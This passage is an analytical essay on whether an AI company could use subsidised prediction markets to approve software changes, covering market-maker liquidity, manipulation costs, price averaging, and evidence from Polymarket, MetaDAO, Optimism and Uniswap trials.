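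The sponsor loses most when traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. If they buy *y* yes contracts and the answer is yes, they collect *y* dollars, but under the cost function they have paid at least *y* − *b* × ln 2. The sponsor can't lose more than *b* × ln 2, about $69, however many people trade. The company refunds one of the two markets for each change, so 200 changes a day put at most $13,900 at risk. These amounts are proportional to *b*.

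| *b* | Cash to move the price from 50 to 80 cents | Average loss if 50% was right | Sponsor's maximum loss per settled market | Maximum loss on 200 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 | $2 | $7 | $1,400 |
| $100 | $92 | $22 | $69 | $13,900 |
| $1,000 | $916 | $223 | $693 | $139,000 |
| $45,000 | $41,200 | $10,000 | $31,200 | $6.2 million |

*Markets that open at even odds.*

The company's markets open at 94 cents because most weeks go well. With *b* at $100, a bad week can cost the sponsor up to $281 and a good week up to $6. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) shows that the average of these maximum losses is *b* times the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the opening forecast. At 94 cents, this is about $23 per settled market, or $4,500 a day. The sponsor pays that much only if traders learn every result in advance, and less if they learn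 less.

Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* "more art than science". If it is too small, a few contracts send the price from one extreme to the other, and if it is too large, even heavy trading barely changes it. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated how much one-sided trading accompanied a five-point price move on that public market. The median was $21,773 among contracts where they could detect any effect of trading on price, and the figure ranged from about $5,200 in the least prominent fifth of markets to $57,000 in the most prominent fifth. With *b* at $100, moving a price from 50 to 55 cents costs $10.54. To match the Polymarket median, the company would need a *b* of about $207,000.

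### Setting *b* against a $10,000 gain

If a trader gains $10,000 from an approval and has to push a price from 50 to 80 cents to get it, a *b* of about $45,000 makes the average trading loss as large as the gain. But the supplier needs to move the price by only two cents. Suppose the chance of a good week is 94% whatever the company does, and the supplier raises the approve price from 94 to 96 cents. The supplier pays about 0.41 × *b* for the contracts, but they are worth nearly that much, so the average loss is only 0.0045 × *b*. With *b* at $100, the supplier spends $41 and loses an average of 45 cents.

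To raise the average loss to $10,000, the company needs a *b* of about $2.2 million. The supplier would then also need about $890,000 in cash, which might be the greater obstacle. But by Hanson's formula, the company itself could lose an average of up to $500,000 per settled market, or $100 million a day. It would actually lose less, because traders don't know the future. Even so, an honest trader who correctly moved one approve price from 94 to 97 cents would collect about $21,000. The market maker offers everybody the same terms, so raising *b* to make manipulation more expensive also makes the company overpay for accurate prices.

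Widening the margin is cheaper. If the approve price had to reach 98 cents, the supplier would lose about six times as much for the same *b*, so a *b* of $374,000 would be enough. But few changes to a large system improve the chance of a good week by four points, so the company would approve almost nothing. Chen and Pennock describe another option, a market maker by Othman and colleagues whose *b* grows as people trade. The company could start with a small *b* and pay for a deeper market only where people traded. But the supplier could still move the price cheaply in a market where nobody else had traded.

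If the company knows that the supplier gains $10,000 from approval, it can charge the supplier $10,000 whenever it approves the change. Boutilier's compensation rules apply this idea to a single expert with a stake in the decision, so that the payment and the private gain add up to a proper score. When the decision-maker knows the stake only roughly, Boutilier finds that the payment needs to penalise false reports strongly only near the point where the decision changes. A market maker could copy this by concentrating its liquidity around the passing margin.

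Liquidity gives much weaker protection in the hold market, because the company refunds the supplier's trades if the push succeeds. Lowering the hold price from 94 to 92 cents takes about $2 when *b* is $100 and $47,000 when *b* is $2.2 million. With a larger *b*, the supplier needs more cash up front but still gets it all back after a successful push.

### Why thin markets attract no informed traders

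The company could save the subsidy by letting traders deal only with one another, but then they might not trade. Suppose two engineers have each studied the new retry code, and one offers to buy approve contracts at 96 cents. The other should wonder what the buyer has found out, because every dollar that one of them gains comes from the other. The offer is worth accepting only if the buyer is mistaken, and the buyer has the same worry about anyone who accepts. In their no-trade theorem of 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not trade if their only reason to do so is private information.

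Real exchanges avoid this problem because some people bet for fun, want insurance or overrate their own judgement. Those people gather around a few questions, and informed traders follow them. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports that Polymarket contracts on the winner of a basketball game averaged more than 10,000 trades and $1.4 million in volume, while contracts on how individual players would perform averaged 13 trades and $253. Questions about retry code are unlikely to attract people who bet for fun.

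Hanson designed the market scoring rule for the extreme case in which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. In an ordinary market, nobody would bet against this person, so the price would not reflect what they know. A market maker will take the bet, and the sponsor's expected loss pays the person for the information.

With *b* at $100, traders earn little for correcting a price. A trader who estimates the chance of a good week at 98% and finds the approve price at 94 can spend $110 on contracts and expect to gain $1.89 if the company approves. For that gain to cover $100 of an engineer's time, *b* would have to be about $5,300. If only one investigation in five turned up an error that large, *b* would have to be about $26,500, because the gain from that one would have to cover the cost of all five.

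A week's interest on the $110 is small, and the likelihood of cancellation reduces the average gain much more. The company returns the cash from a cancelled trade within the hour, whereas a cancelled trade on MetaDAO ties up a trader's money for days. Trades that stand are a greater burden, because about 1,400 changes are awaiting their results at once. A trader who held $110 of approve contracts on each would have $154,000 invested in one system, and a single serious incident could wipe out nearly all of it.

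Raising *b* doesn't reward an engineer for finding a dangerous flaw, because traders who get a change blocked earn nothing at any *b*. To pay them, the company would need a lottery like the one Chen, Kash and colleagues designed, or a separate bounty for finding flaws.

An earlier project suggests that such markets may attract few people. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a forecasting market on foreign events funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, or about three users for each open question. DAGGRE paid out $3,000 a month to users regardless of their accuracy. The AI company, by contrast, would open 400 markets a day and close each after an hour.

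### When a sponsor should pay for a price

A forecast is worth paying for only if it might change what the company does. Suppose that without a market the company would release every change its automated reviewer passes. Suppose also that one in 50 of these changes lowers the chance of a good week by ten percentage points, and that a bad week costs $50,000. Each harmful change then costs $5,000 on average. A market that caught half of the harmful changes would be worth $50 for each change the reviewer passes, before subtracting the cost of any good changes the market blocked.

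If the company is willing to lose an average of $50 per change, it can afford a *b* of about $220 in a market that opens at 94 cents. A trader who found a four-point error would earn about $4, which might pay for some analysis by an AI trader, as Buterin hopes.

Six human reviewers are a serious alternative to the market. They would need 50 hours a day to review 200 changes, which would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour, about the same as the market's $4,500 average risk with *b* at $100. Reviewers can also explain what is wrong with a change, while a price only shows that somebody thinks something is wrong. The company pays little for the market when traders have nothing to add, but in that case the market provides no check on the change either.

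A market is easier to justify when more is at stake. If a bad week for the payment system costs $5 million, the same assumptions make a price worth $5,000 per change and justify a *b* of about $22,000. A sponsor with a limited budget would probably do better to fund a few markets on consequential changes than 200 that nobody has a reason to trade in. But traders with an interest in the decision may also pay the most to influence those consequential changes.

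### Fast quotes and slow corrections

A market's speed can mean three things. The time to quote is how long a trader waits for a price. The time to correct an error is how long a price stays wrong after someone could have known it was wrong. The time to learn the outcome is how long it takes to find out whether the forecast was accurate.

A market maker can quote a price within a fraction of a second because it only has to evaluate a formula. But its first quote is the sponsor's opening figure, so the company could approve 200 changes in a second using prices that contained no new information. Fast quotes are useful only if traders have had time to correct the price.

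Some errors disappear within seconds. Cheng and colleagues examined 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's offers during 173 basketball games in early 2026. They looked for prices that contradicted each other, such as a "yes" and a "no" contract that together cost less than the $1 they were certain to pay. A program can find such errors by arithmetic alone. Within single markets, they found only seven cases that a trader could have exploited. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the shortest duration their data could show. Contradictions between related markets, such as a team priced as more likely to win by two points than to win at all, lasted a median of 16 seconds during play. In roughly three quarters of these, a trader could buy only about 15 contracts at the wrong price.

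Prices take longer to absorb news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compared prices on Kalshi, a US prediction exchange, with a statistical model of who would win, minute by minute through 1,438 basketball games. When the model's estimate rose by ten points, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute. When the price moved ten points too little, it made up about two of those points over the next five minutes. In thin markets, prices initially responded less fully to striking events, such as a change of lead. Traders could not have profited from the delay, because the gap between buying and selling prices cost more than the later movement was worth. The prices and the model were equally accurate overall, so part of the shortfall may be error in the model, but the later movement suggests that part of it is real.

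A delay like this could change the company's decision. Suppose the approve price is 98 cents and the hold price is 94 when a test result lowers the true chance of a good week after approval to 95%. The approve price should now lead by only one point, too little for approval. But if traders make 64% of the correction in the first minute, the approve price falls only to 96.1 cents, and a company acting on that price would release the change.

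Basketball is also an easy case because the score is public and unambiguous, and thousands of people are watching it. But traders have to notice a test result and then interpret it. On Manifold, where many markets had no visitors for days, false prices lasted for weeks.

### Averaging over days, minutes or seconds

MetaDAO averages its prices over several days, weighting each price by how long it lasted. The code that Neodyme reviewed updates the average at most once a minute, so a three-day window allows more than 4,000 readings and a five-minute window allows five.

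Averaging over one hour protects the approve price well. To raise the average from 94 to 96 cents, a supplier would have to keep the price at $1 for 20 minutes. The hold price is much easier to manipulate because it can fall much further than the approve price can rise. If someone drives it from 94 cents to 1 cent, the average drops by two cents in about 80 seconds. With *b* at $100, this takes about $450, which the company refunds if it approves the change. MetaDAO's limit on how far the recorded price can move in a minute would prevent this, but it also slows justified corrections. At one cent a minute, a fall of ten cents takes ten minutes to register in full.

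Polymarket's bets on the price of Bitcoin provide a real test of averaging. In February 2026 the site introduced a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute window higher than it started. Traders could buy the contract and then trade Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to change the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that one-sided Bitcoin trading in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% after the launch. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual final burst of trading, a side that traders had rated at least 90% likely to win lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. For the fifteen-minute contract, late trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

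In August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had only a sixth of its former effect. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million in the affected windows in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked these accounts partly for their profits. But the remaining pushes also stopped changing results, which is better evidence that averaging worked.

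This manipulation targeted the price that settles a contract, whereas the AI company needs to protect the price that determines a decision. The Bitcoin market also differs in having many traders. In a typical five-minute window, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, so anyone trying to hold the price up for a whole minute had to keep buying from them. In an empty market, the supplier's single $41 purchase keeps the approve price at 96 cents for the full hour.

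Members of the blockchain project Kleros debated how long a price should be averaged when they discussed *KIP-84*, a proposal to lengthen the averaging period in their decision market from 24 hours to seven days. At the time, the market predicted that another proposal would lower the token's price by 2%, which would have led to that proposal's rejection. Yet a separate prediction market gave the same proposal a better than 70% chance of passing. Supporters of a longer period concluded that traders expected the decision market's prediction to reverse before the end, either because the market was inefficient or because somebody would manipulate the last day. A critic replied that the real problem was low trading volume, and that a rich trader could hold a false price for a week as easily as for a day. Supporters answered that other traders would then have several days to sell to that trader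 above fair value.

Both sides are partly right, because a longer window helps only if an informed trader arrives during it. Suppose one looks at each market once every half hour on average, at random times. The chance that nobody looks is about 14% in a one-hour window, 85% in five minutes and more than 99% in ten seconds. Shortening the window therefore excludes most opposing traders well before it hinders the supplier, who knows in advance when to trade. Programs that watch every market continuously would lower the chance that nobody looks.

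Longer windows also have problems. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* says that MetaDAO's average gives the first day as much weight as the last, although most people pay attention only near the end. Kleros members suggested leaving out the first two days, because whoever supplies the first liquidity can set an absurd starting price. Neodyme found that MetaDAO's average kept changing after the deadline until somebody triggered the final count, so a late price move could still reverse a result. Neodyme rated this risk low, and MetaDAO accepted it. For a company that makes 200 decisions a day, the program would need to stop the average at the deadline.

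### Seven days to learn the result

The company waits a week to learn whether a forecast was right, however quickly it decides. A trader who misjudges a certain kind of change can repeat the mistake on about 1,400 changes before the first result arrives. Faster markets only increase the number of decisions made during that week.

Traders may also foresee a failure without knowing when it will happen. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) compares Polymarket prices with the dates of 208 geopolitical events. One day before the first reports, prices correctly predicted only 56% of the events, although they were right about all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates are known in advance. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. Similarly, an engineer may be sure that a slow memory leak will eventually bring a system down, but not whether it will take five days or nine. If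 it takes nine, the seven-day contract pays in full and the engineer who bet against the change loses. A 30-day contract would still be open when the system failed, but traders' money would then be tied up in about 6,000 changes awaiting results.

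## What traders are paid on, and what trials have shown

The contract pays on one good week, but the company wants a system that keeps working. An engineer who is right about a memory leak but wrong about its date therefore loses money. Traders study whatever their contracts pay on, and the decision rule picks the action that does best by that measure, so any gap between the measure and the company's real aim affects its decisions. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) distinguishes markets in a token's price, such as MetaDAO's, from markets in a chosen metric, which Hajjar's company Butter builds.

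A usable metric has to become known soon, or traders' money stays locked up and nobody learns from mistakes. It must be hard for people with a stake in the decision to fake. The decision must also affect it by more than the noise, and it must stay close to what the organisation cares about. These demands conflict. The number of failed requests in the first hour after a release is available quickly and sensitive to the change, but it may not reveal a security hole. The AI company's annual profit is closer to what its owners want, but no single change to retry code will visibly move it.

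The seven-day contract is a compromise, and it is poor at detecting small effects. If a change raises the chance of a good week from 94% to 95%, the company would need about 4,500 independent weeks each with and without the change to distinguish the effect from luck. Traders can still forecast an effect this small from tests and experience, but a year of results will reveal little about which traders were right.

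### Optimism's contest between a market and a council

Optimism, a network of blockchains known as the Superchain, gives grants to projects to attract users. In spring 2025, a decision market and Optimism's usual committee, the Grants Council, each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The aim was to increase total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of what users have deposited in a project's programs.

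Optimism asked forecasters which projects would grow most if they received a grant. The forecasters bet with play tokens, and those with a record in Optimism's governance started with more. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low, and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. Butter, which ran the markets, ranked the projects by their average price over the 24 hours to noon on 20 March. The forecasts covered the 84 days to 12 June, after which the best forecasters could win real OP.

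According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 4,122 sign-ups, about nine in ten, were suspected bots. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. Almost 89% of these forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance before.

| Project | Growth the market forecast | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
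| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

*The eight projects that the market or the council placed in its top five.*

The market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets. The council had scored it at 16 points, one fewer than Reservoir in fifth place. If the council had given it two more points, both lists would have included it and most of the difference would have disappeared. The market's list contained the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list.

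Both the market and the council ranked Rocket Pool highly, but its TVL on the Superchain stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit in other projects, and Optimism thinks forecasters confused growth in those deposits with growth in Rocket Pool itself. A trader who read the definition closely could have bet against the $59 million forecast, but play money gave traders little reason to do so.

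The growth forecasts for the five winners add up to about $239 million. A council member who replied to the findings put their actual growth at about $31 million, so the forecasts were nearly eight times that. Forecasters had no money to lose, and projects that wanted a grant could push up their own estimates. Optimism also suspects that the markets' starting point of $50 million anchored the forecasts, and all of the top ten were within $13 million of it.

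An error that raises every forecast equally doesn't change the ranking, but small unequal errors could have changed this one. Polynomial's final price was 0.41237 and sixth-placed Silo's was 0.41201. If those prices correspond to about $41.2 million, the grant depended on a difference of about $36,000, while the winners' forecasts were too high by an average of about $40 million each.

The council member also objected to the comparison. The council usually evaluates detailed plans for using a grant, but this time it had little more than a list of names, and the member had left some voting slots blank. The member suggested random selection as a better benchmark. The Optimism Foundation answered that the council could have run its normal application process, and that the foundation had advised it to. If the council chose to work with less information than usual, the trial is weak evidence of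 how a market compares with a well-informed committee.

TVL also moves with crypto prices. A project holding $100 million of ether would show $30 million of growth if ether rose 30%, even if nobody deposited anything. The council member asked for the results in euros and ether as well, to see how much of the growth was new money.

In a follow-up to its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism examined whether the market's grants had caused growth. Polynomial and Silo had almost the same forecast, but only Polynomial received one of the market's grants, so comparing projects just above and below the cutoff resembles a random trial. The comparison is imperfect because the council gave grants of the same size to Silo and four other projects below the cutoff. Across 8,514 daily observations, the market's winners at first seemed to grow more, but the statistically significant effect disappeared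 once the analysis allowed for each project's growth before the grants. With only five winners, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but the trial gives no good evidence that the market directed money where it made a difference. The forecasters may simply have recognised projects that were already growing.

Even the headline result is uncertain. Butter, which was promoting its markets, later credited their picks with $22.5 million of TVL and the council's with $2.5 million. That gap of $20 million is smaller than the $32.5 million gap Optimism reported, although both organisations take their figures from the same public database.

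### The same idea with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto exchange, tried Butter's markets with real money in July 2025. Four lending projects, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, competed for $100,000 to grow on Unichain, Uniswap's blockchain. After five days of trading, the grant would go to the project with the highest forecast TVL (Geer, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, 2025). Morpho won (Uniswap Foundation, *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025).

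Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports that forecasters traded $70,000 in all and that Morpho's 30-day average TVL came to about $207 million. The Uniswap Foundation had committed $250,000 to Butter. It set aside another $100,000 to subsidise traders in this round and a second one, according to its *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*. The market took far more money to run than it attracted in bets, though a first trial usually costs more than later ones.

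Morpho's $207 million was more than it had predicted. Liam, who wrote its application, expected an average of $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it. But Morpho's own DAO had approved $500,000 of rewards for users on Unichain, and Walsh lists a separate $250,000 from the foundation for the same purpose. The $100,000 grant was less than an eighth of the combined $850,000, so nobody can say how much of the $207 million it brought in. Walsh also gives Morpho's TVL in September as $141 million, so either a lot of money left or the two figures count different things.

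The applications show that the project with the highest expected TVL isn't always the one a grant would help most. Euler's *Unichain growth CFM 1* predicted a TVL of $188 million without the grant, more than Morpho expected with it. Euler aimed for $50 to $100 of growth per dollar spent, so a $100,000 grant would add $5 million to $10 million. If traders had believed both applications, Euler would have won, although Morpho expected the grant to add $35 million. To reward the difference a grant makes, the foundation would have needed a second market for each project, on its TVL without the grant.

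TVL is also easy to inflate. The Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* says TVL includes borrowed funds. Suppose somebody deposits $100, borrows $80 against it, deposits the $80, borrows $64 against that, and so on. The deposits add up to $500, although only $100 of new money has arrived. Traders do this for ordinary reasons too, and Morpho's application lists encouraging such loops among Unichain's growth plans. A project could meet the target this way without attracting many new users.

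The foundation planned a second round in August with two grants of $400,000. Walsh's update gives the result of the first round but doesn't mention the second.

### Three years of betting on token prices

MetaDAO has a much longer record. Between its launch in November 2023 and March 2025, it ran 62 decision markets for nine organisations, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. Traders had made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million in these markets since May 2024. Galaxy's average of 246 trades per decision implies about 42 decisions, averaging about $54,000 of trading each. Several organisations kept their usual token votes alongside the markets.

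More recent counts are harder to check. A profile by indiebuidl lists more than 96 proposals in 14 organisations, including an approved $5.9 million token sale to the investment firm Paradigm. It also counts a fundraising by the company Hurupay as rejected by the market, but Hurupay had failed to raise its minimum. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from October 2026, says decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 organisations, an average of about $2.3 million each.

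The total from Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, is much larger than the one treasury figure that comes directly from MetaDAO, which is about $1.25 million. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* took that figure from MetaDAO's live dashboard in July 2026, and most of it was USDC in the organisation's own market maker. If both figures are right, nearly all the money belongs to other organisations, many of which probably raised it through MetaDAO. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six fundraising launches on MetaDAO in that quarter. A new market maker lends part of each organisation's ordinary trading funds to its decision markets, which helps with the shortage of liquidity. Umia, a newer service that offers similar markets on other blockchains, had not announced a confirmed fundraising by July.

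Organisations have followed the prices even when their leaders disagreed. Bankless reports that MetaDAO once destroyed some of its tokens against its team's wishes, and that an investment fund called mtnCapital closed and refunded its holders after a market approved the closure. Traders also defeated Ben Hawkins's attempt to buy tokens cheaply. But nothing in the record measures how good the decisions were. MetaDAO redeems the winning tokens as soon as it decides, so no later result shows whether traders were right. Nobody sees what the price would have been under the other option, either.

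The token's price also reflects much besides good management. According to Blockworks Research, META briefly rose by about 20% in late July 2026 when the Korean exchange Upbit listed it. Blockworks attributes the month's 58% gain more to new places to trade than to income. MetaDAO's quarterly revenue had fallen from $2.52 million at the end of 2025 to $556,000. News of this kind moves the PASS and FAIL prices together, but a proposal needs only a small lead to pass, so the decision could change if one market briefly lags the other. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that token-price markets can't yet run safely without people who screen proposals.

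### Outcomes that a trader can cause

Some traders bet on five-minute Bitcoin prices and then traded Bitcoin to change the result. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, out of roughly 243,000 that traded the contract. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the five-minute windows with unusual late trading. In those windows, ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

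The price movements are better evidence of manipulation than the accounts' profits, because the researchers picked these accounts partly for being profitable. Late trading rose most in the roughly 6% of windows where the bet was nearly even and a small push could decide it. In those windows, the Bitcoin price reversed about a quarter of its last-minute movement within ten seconds, whereas a price that had moved on real news would have stayed put. When the push favored the side that was slightly behind, that side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows.

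The AI company's contracts have the same weakness, because somebody with access to the live system could cause a serious incident. About 1,400 changes are awaiting results at any time, and one incident makes the week count as bad for all of them. Suppose a saboteur bets $10 against a good week in each of the two markets for every change. The gap between the two prices stays about the same, so the company's decisions don't change. With the market maker's *b* at $100, each $10 buys 101 contracts that pay $1 each after a bad week. The company refunds half of the trades. The other half cost $14,000 over seven days and pay about $142,000 if there is a single incident.

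Polymarket stopped the Bitcoin manipulation by settling on a 60-second average. The company could similarly pay in proportion to the hours the system worked. An hour-long outage would then lower a contract's value by 0.6 cents instead of to zero, and sabotage would earn almost nothing. But traders would also earn very little for foreseeing a short, disastrous incident, such as the theft of customer data.

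Traders may also cooperate. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade one after the other and then vote, with a contract that pays the average of their votes. They could be two reviewers who bet on whether an incident will count as serious and then classify it. Under the logarithmic rule, the first can move the price from 50 to 80 cents. The second then does best by moving it to $1 and voting yes, whatever the evidence. If both vote yes, the first earns ln(0.80 ÷ 0.50), or 0.47 units, and the second earns 0.22.

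The first trader's price is then always 80 or 20, so it reveals very little about what either reviewer knows. This arrangement fails if the second person is unlikely to trade. But in one of the paper's examples, which uses a different scoring rule, the price is informative only if the second person doesn't trade more than about 95% of the time. A company should therefore keep people who classify incidents out of the market.

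### Traders who already know the outcome

A trader can also profit from knowing an outcome in advance. Fortune (2026) describes a Polymarket account that made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro would leave office before the end of January. The owner opened the account a week before Maduro was captured and became the largest holder of "yes" contracts before news of the raid came out.

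This may not be unusual. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, looked for accounts that bet at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35% or less. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that 152 of the suspicious accounts had bet on military events, winning 97.2% of the time and making $8 million. We would expect a high success rate among accounts that attracted attention because they won, but the authorities have also made arrests in some insider cases.

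Informed bets make prices more accurate, which is why Hanson wants insiders to trade, but they also reveal what the insiders know. According to Landymore, when one of the suspicious accounts bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, two other bettors copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. If the AI company's hold price fell sharply from 94 to 80 cents while an urgent security fix was waiting for approval, anyone who could see the market would learn that the live system had a serious weakness. The company would have to keep such prices private, which would also keep out informed outsiders.

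Insiders may delay a warning until they have placed their bets. With *b* at $100, an engineer who finds a flaw can make only a few dollars this way. In the payment system's market, where a *b* of $22,000 might be justified, the same trade would earn 220 times as much.

An insider can influence an outcome as well as know about it in advance. The team behind P2P.me, a company raising money through MetaDAO, bet $20,000 on Polymarket that the raise would reach its $6 million target. According to Blockworks Research's *P2P’s costly stunt*, the team already had a spoken promise of $3 million from the investment firm Multicoin. People who took the other side of the bet didn't know that half the target had been promised.

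### Incidents that stay out of the record

A contract on serious incidents pays only on incidents that somebody records in time. In 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company with large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any by the end of May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose this until June. Polymarket said confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and the "yes" contracts fell below one cent. Galaxy (2026) points out that people who had correctly predicted the sale lost everything they had bet, while "yes" won in the contracts with later deadlines.

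Holders of a separate token vote on such disputes, and more than 1,150 markets had already been disputed in 2026. LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing* reports that one account cast 3.11 million votes for "no" and that Galaxy had a large position in the May contract. Galaxy therefore had a financial interest in its complaint, but the dates of the sale and the disclosure are not in doubt.

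An AI company has more reason than Strategy to be slow. Its staff decide which incidents to investigate and which to call serious, and a long list may bring bad publicity or attention from regulators. If the company missed the same share of incidents whatever it decided, its prices would be too high, but the better action would usually still have the higher price. Missing half of all incidents would halve the gap between the two prices, so the company would hold back some useful changes.

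The worse case is a change that reduces the company's ability to notice incidents. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 6% if the company holds a change and 7% if it approves it. The change also removes some logging, so the share of incidents that staff notice falls from 90% to 45%. The contracts then record a bad week 5.4% of the time after a hold and about 3.2% of the time after an approval. Honest traders price the hold market at 94.6 cents and the approve market at 96.8. The gap exceeds the two-point margin, so the company releases the change even though it makes the system less safe and harder to monitor.

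A company could settle its contracts on the findings of an outside investigator who has access to the logs and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. Investigating all 200 changes a day would cost too much, but the investigator could examine a random 1% of them. The company would multiply the payouts on those by 100 and refund trades on the rest. Traders would expect the same reward as if every change were examined, though they would face the same rare, very large gains and losses as under Chen and colleagues' lottery. Unlike with the lottery, the company wouldn't have to release any bad changes to get honest forecasts about what it did release. The investigator must also examine the logging itself, because incidents that weren't logged would be missed.

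### Harms that arrive late or leave nobody to collect

Some harms take years to appear. A change to how a model handles medical questions might slowly mislead people without causing an incident that week. Suppose a trader pays 90 cents for a contract that settles in ten years, and believes it has a 94% chance of paying $1. The expected gain is about 4%, or less than half a percent a year. The trader could earn 6% a year on a safe investment instead. The company could pay interest on the stakes, but at 200 changes a day it would have 730,000 decisions awaiting a result after ten years, and traders would have to trust the company to still exist and pay them.

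Contracts on warning signs would settle sooner. The company could pay traders based on the number of harmful answers that testers find in a month, or on near misses. These measures are further from the harm that matters, and staff can improve them without making anything safer, for example by giving testers easier questions.

No choice of date helps if the harm leaves nobody able to collect. Suppose a change raises the chance of a good week from 94% to 97% in every case except one, a 5% chance of a catastrophe after which money is worthless. Let *g* be the chance of a good week without the catastrophe, *k* the chance of the catastrophe, and *v* what a dollar would be worth to the trader afterwards, as a fraction of its value now. Someone who buys an approve contract at price *p* expects to gain

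(1 − *k*) × (*g* − *p*) − *k* × *p* × *v*

If money is worth nothing to traders after a catastrophe (*v* = 0), they break even at *p* = *g*, whatever the chance of catastrophe. The approve price is then 97 cents and the hold price is 94, so the company approves the change. If a dollar kept its full value, the approve price would be about 92 cents and the company would hold the change. With a 5% chance of catastrophe (*k*), the approve price falls below the 96 cents needed for approval only if traders value money after the catastrophe at about a fifth or more of its present value.

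A larger subsidy doesn't help, because the extra money is also worthless after a catastrophe. Betting directly on the catastrophe also fails, because nobody would pay much for a contract that pays out only when money has lost its value. For such risks, the company would have to base traders' pay on something that happens before the catastrophe.

### Letting the last forecast settle the bet

A market could pay traders for predicting what later traders will think. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that can settle without anyone observing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and make one forecast each. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the market scores everyone else against the final forecast.

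Suppose the forecast probability that a change is safe is 80%, a trader raises it to 88%, and the final forecast is 90%. At $100 per unit of score, the trader earns 0.9 × ln(0.88 ÷ 0.80) + 0.1 × ln(0.12 ÷ 0.20), or 0.035 units ($3.47). The person who makes the final forecast has seen all the earlier ones and has some evidence of their own. A trader's best guess of that final forecast is their own honest belief, as long as enough other people will add information that the trader can't steer it.

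This would let traders collect within the hour on bets about a harm that might take ten years to appear, or about a catastrophe. The company could also pay out on both markets, because it wouldn't need to see the outcome of the option it rejects.

The proof requires traders to be rational, to share initial beliefs about how evidence relates to the outcome, and to have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. It also requires many informed people. *Carroll Mechanisms*, which considered using these markets for governance decisions, concludes that traders may not be honest without shared initial beliefs, although the markets might still be useful. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe often start from very different beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that forecasts of rare, extreme outcomes may be hard to obtain and that errors in them could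 be disastrous.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares such a market to a financial bubble, because the contracts have no value apart from what later traders say. It describes a market on scientific replications that correctly predicted 75% of the results. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers settled the bets on the final prices, but traders had placed their bets expecting to be paid according to the studies' results. The market's accuracy is therefore no evidence that traders would be honest if they knew that only prices counted.

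Srinivasan and colleagues' design pays nothing when everybody repeats the same uninformative forecast, because nobody has improved on an earlier one. But traders can still agree on a false forecast. Suppose the true chance of a good week is 94%, and a group raises the approve price from 94 to 99 cents and keeps it there until the end. The first trader to raise it earns $3.34 whatever happens to the system. If the company paid on the actual outcome, that trader would lose $5.88 on average. A trader with a stake in the decision and several accounts would have an even stronger reason to do this, because the false price would also get the decision approved.

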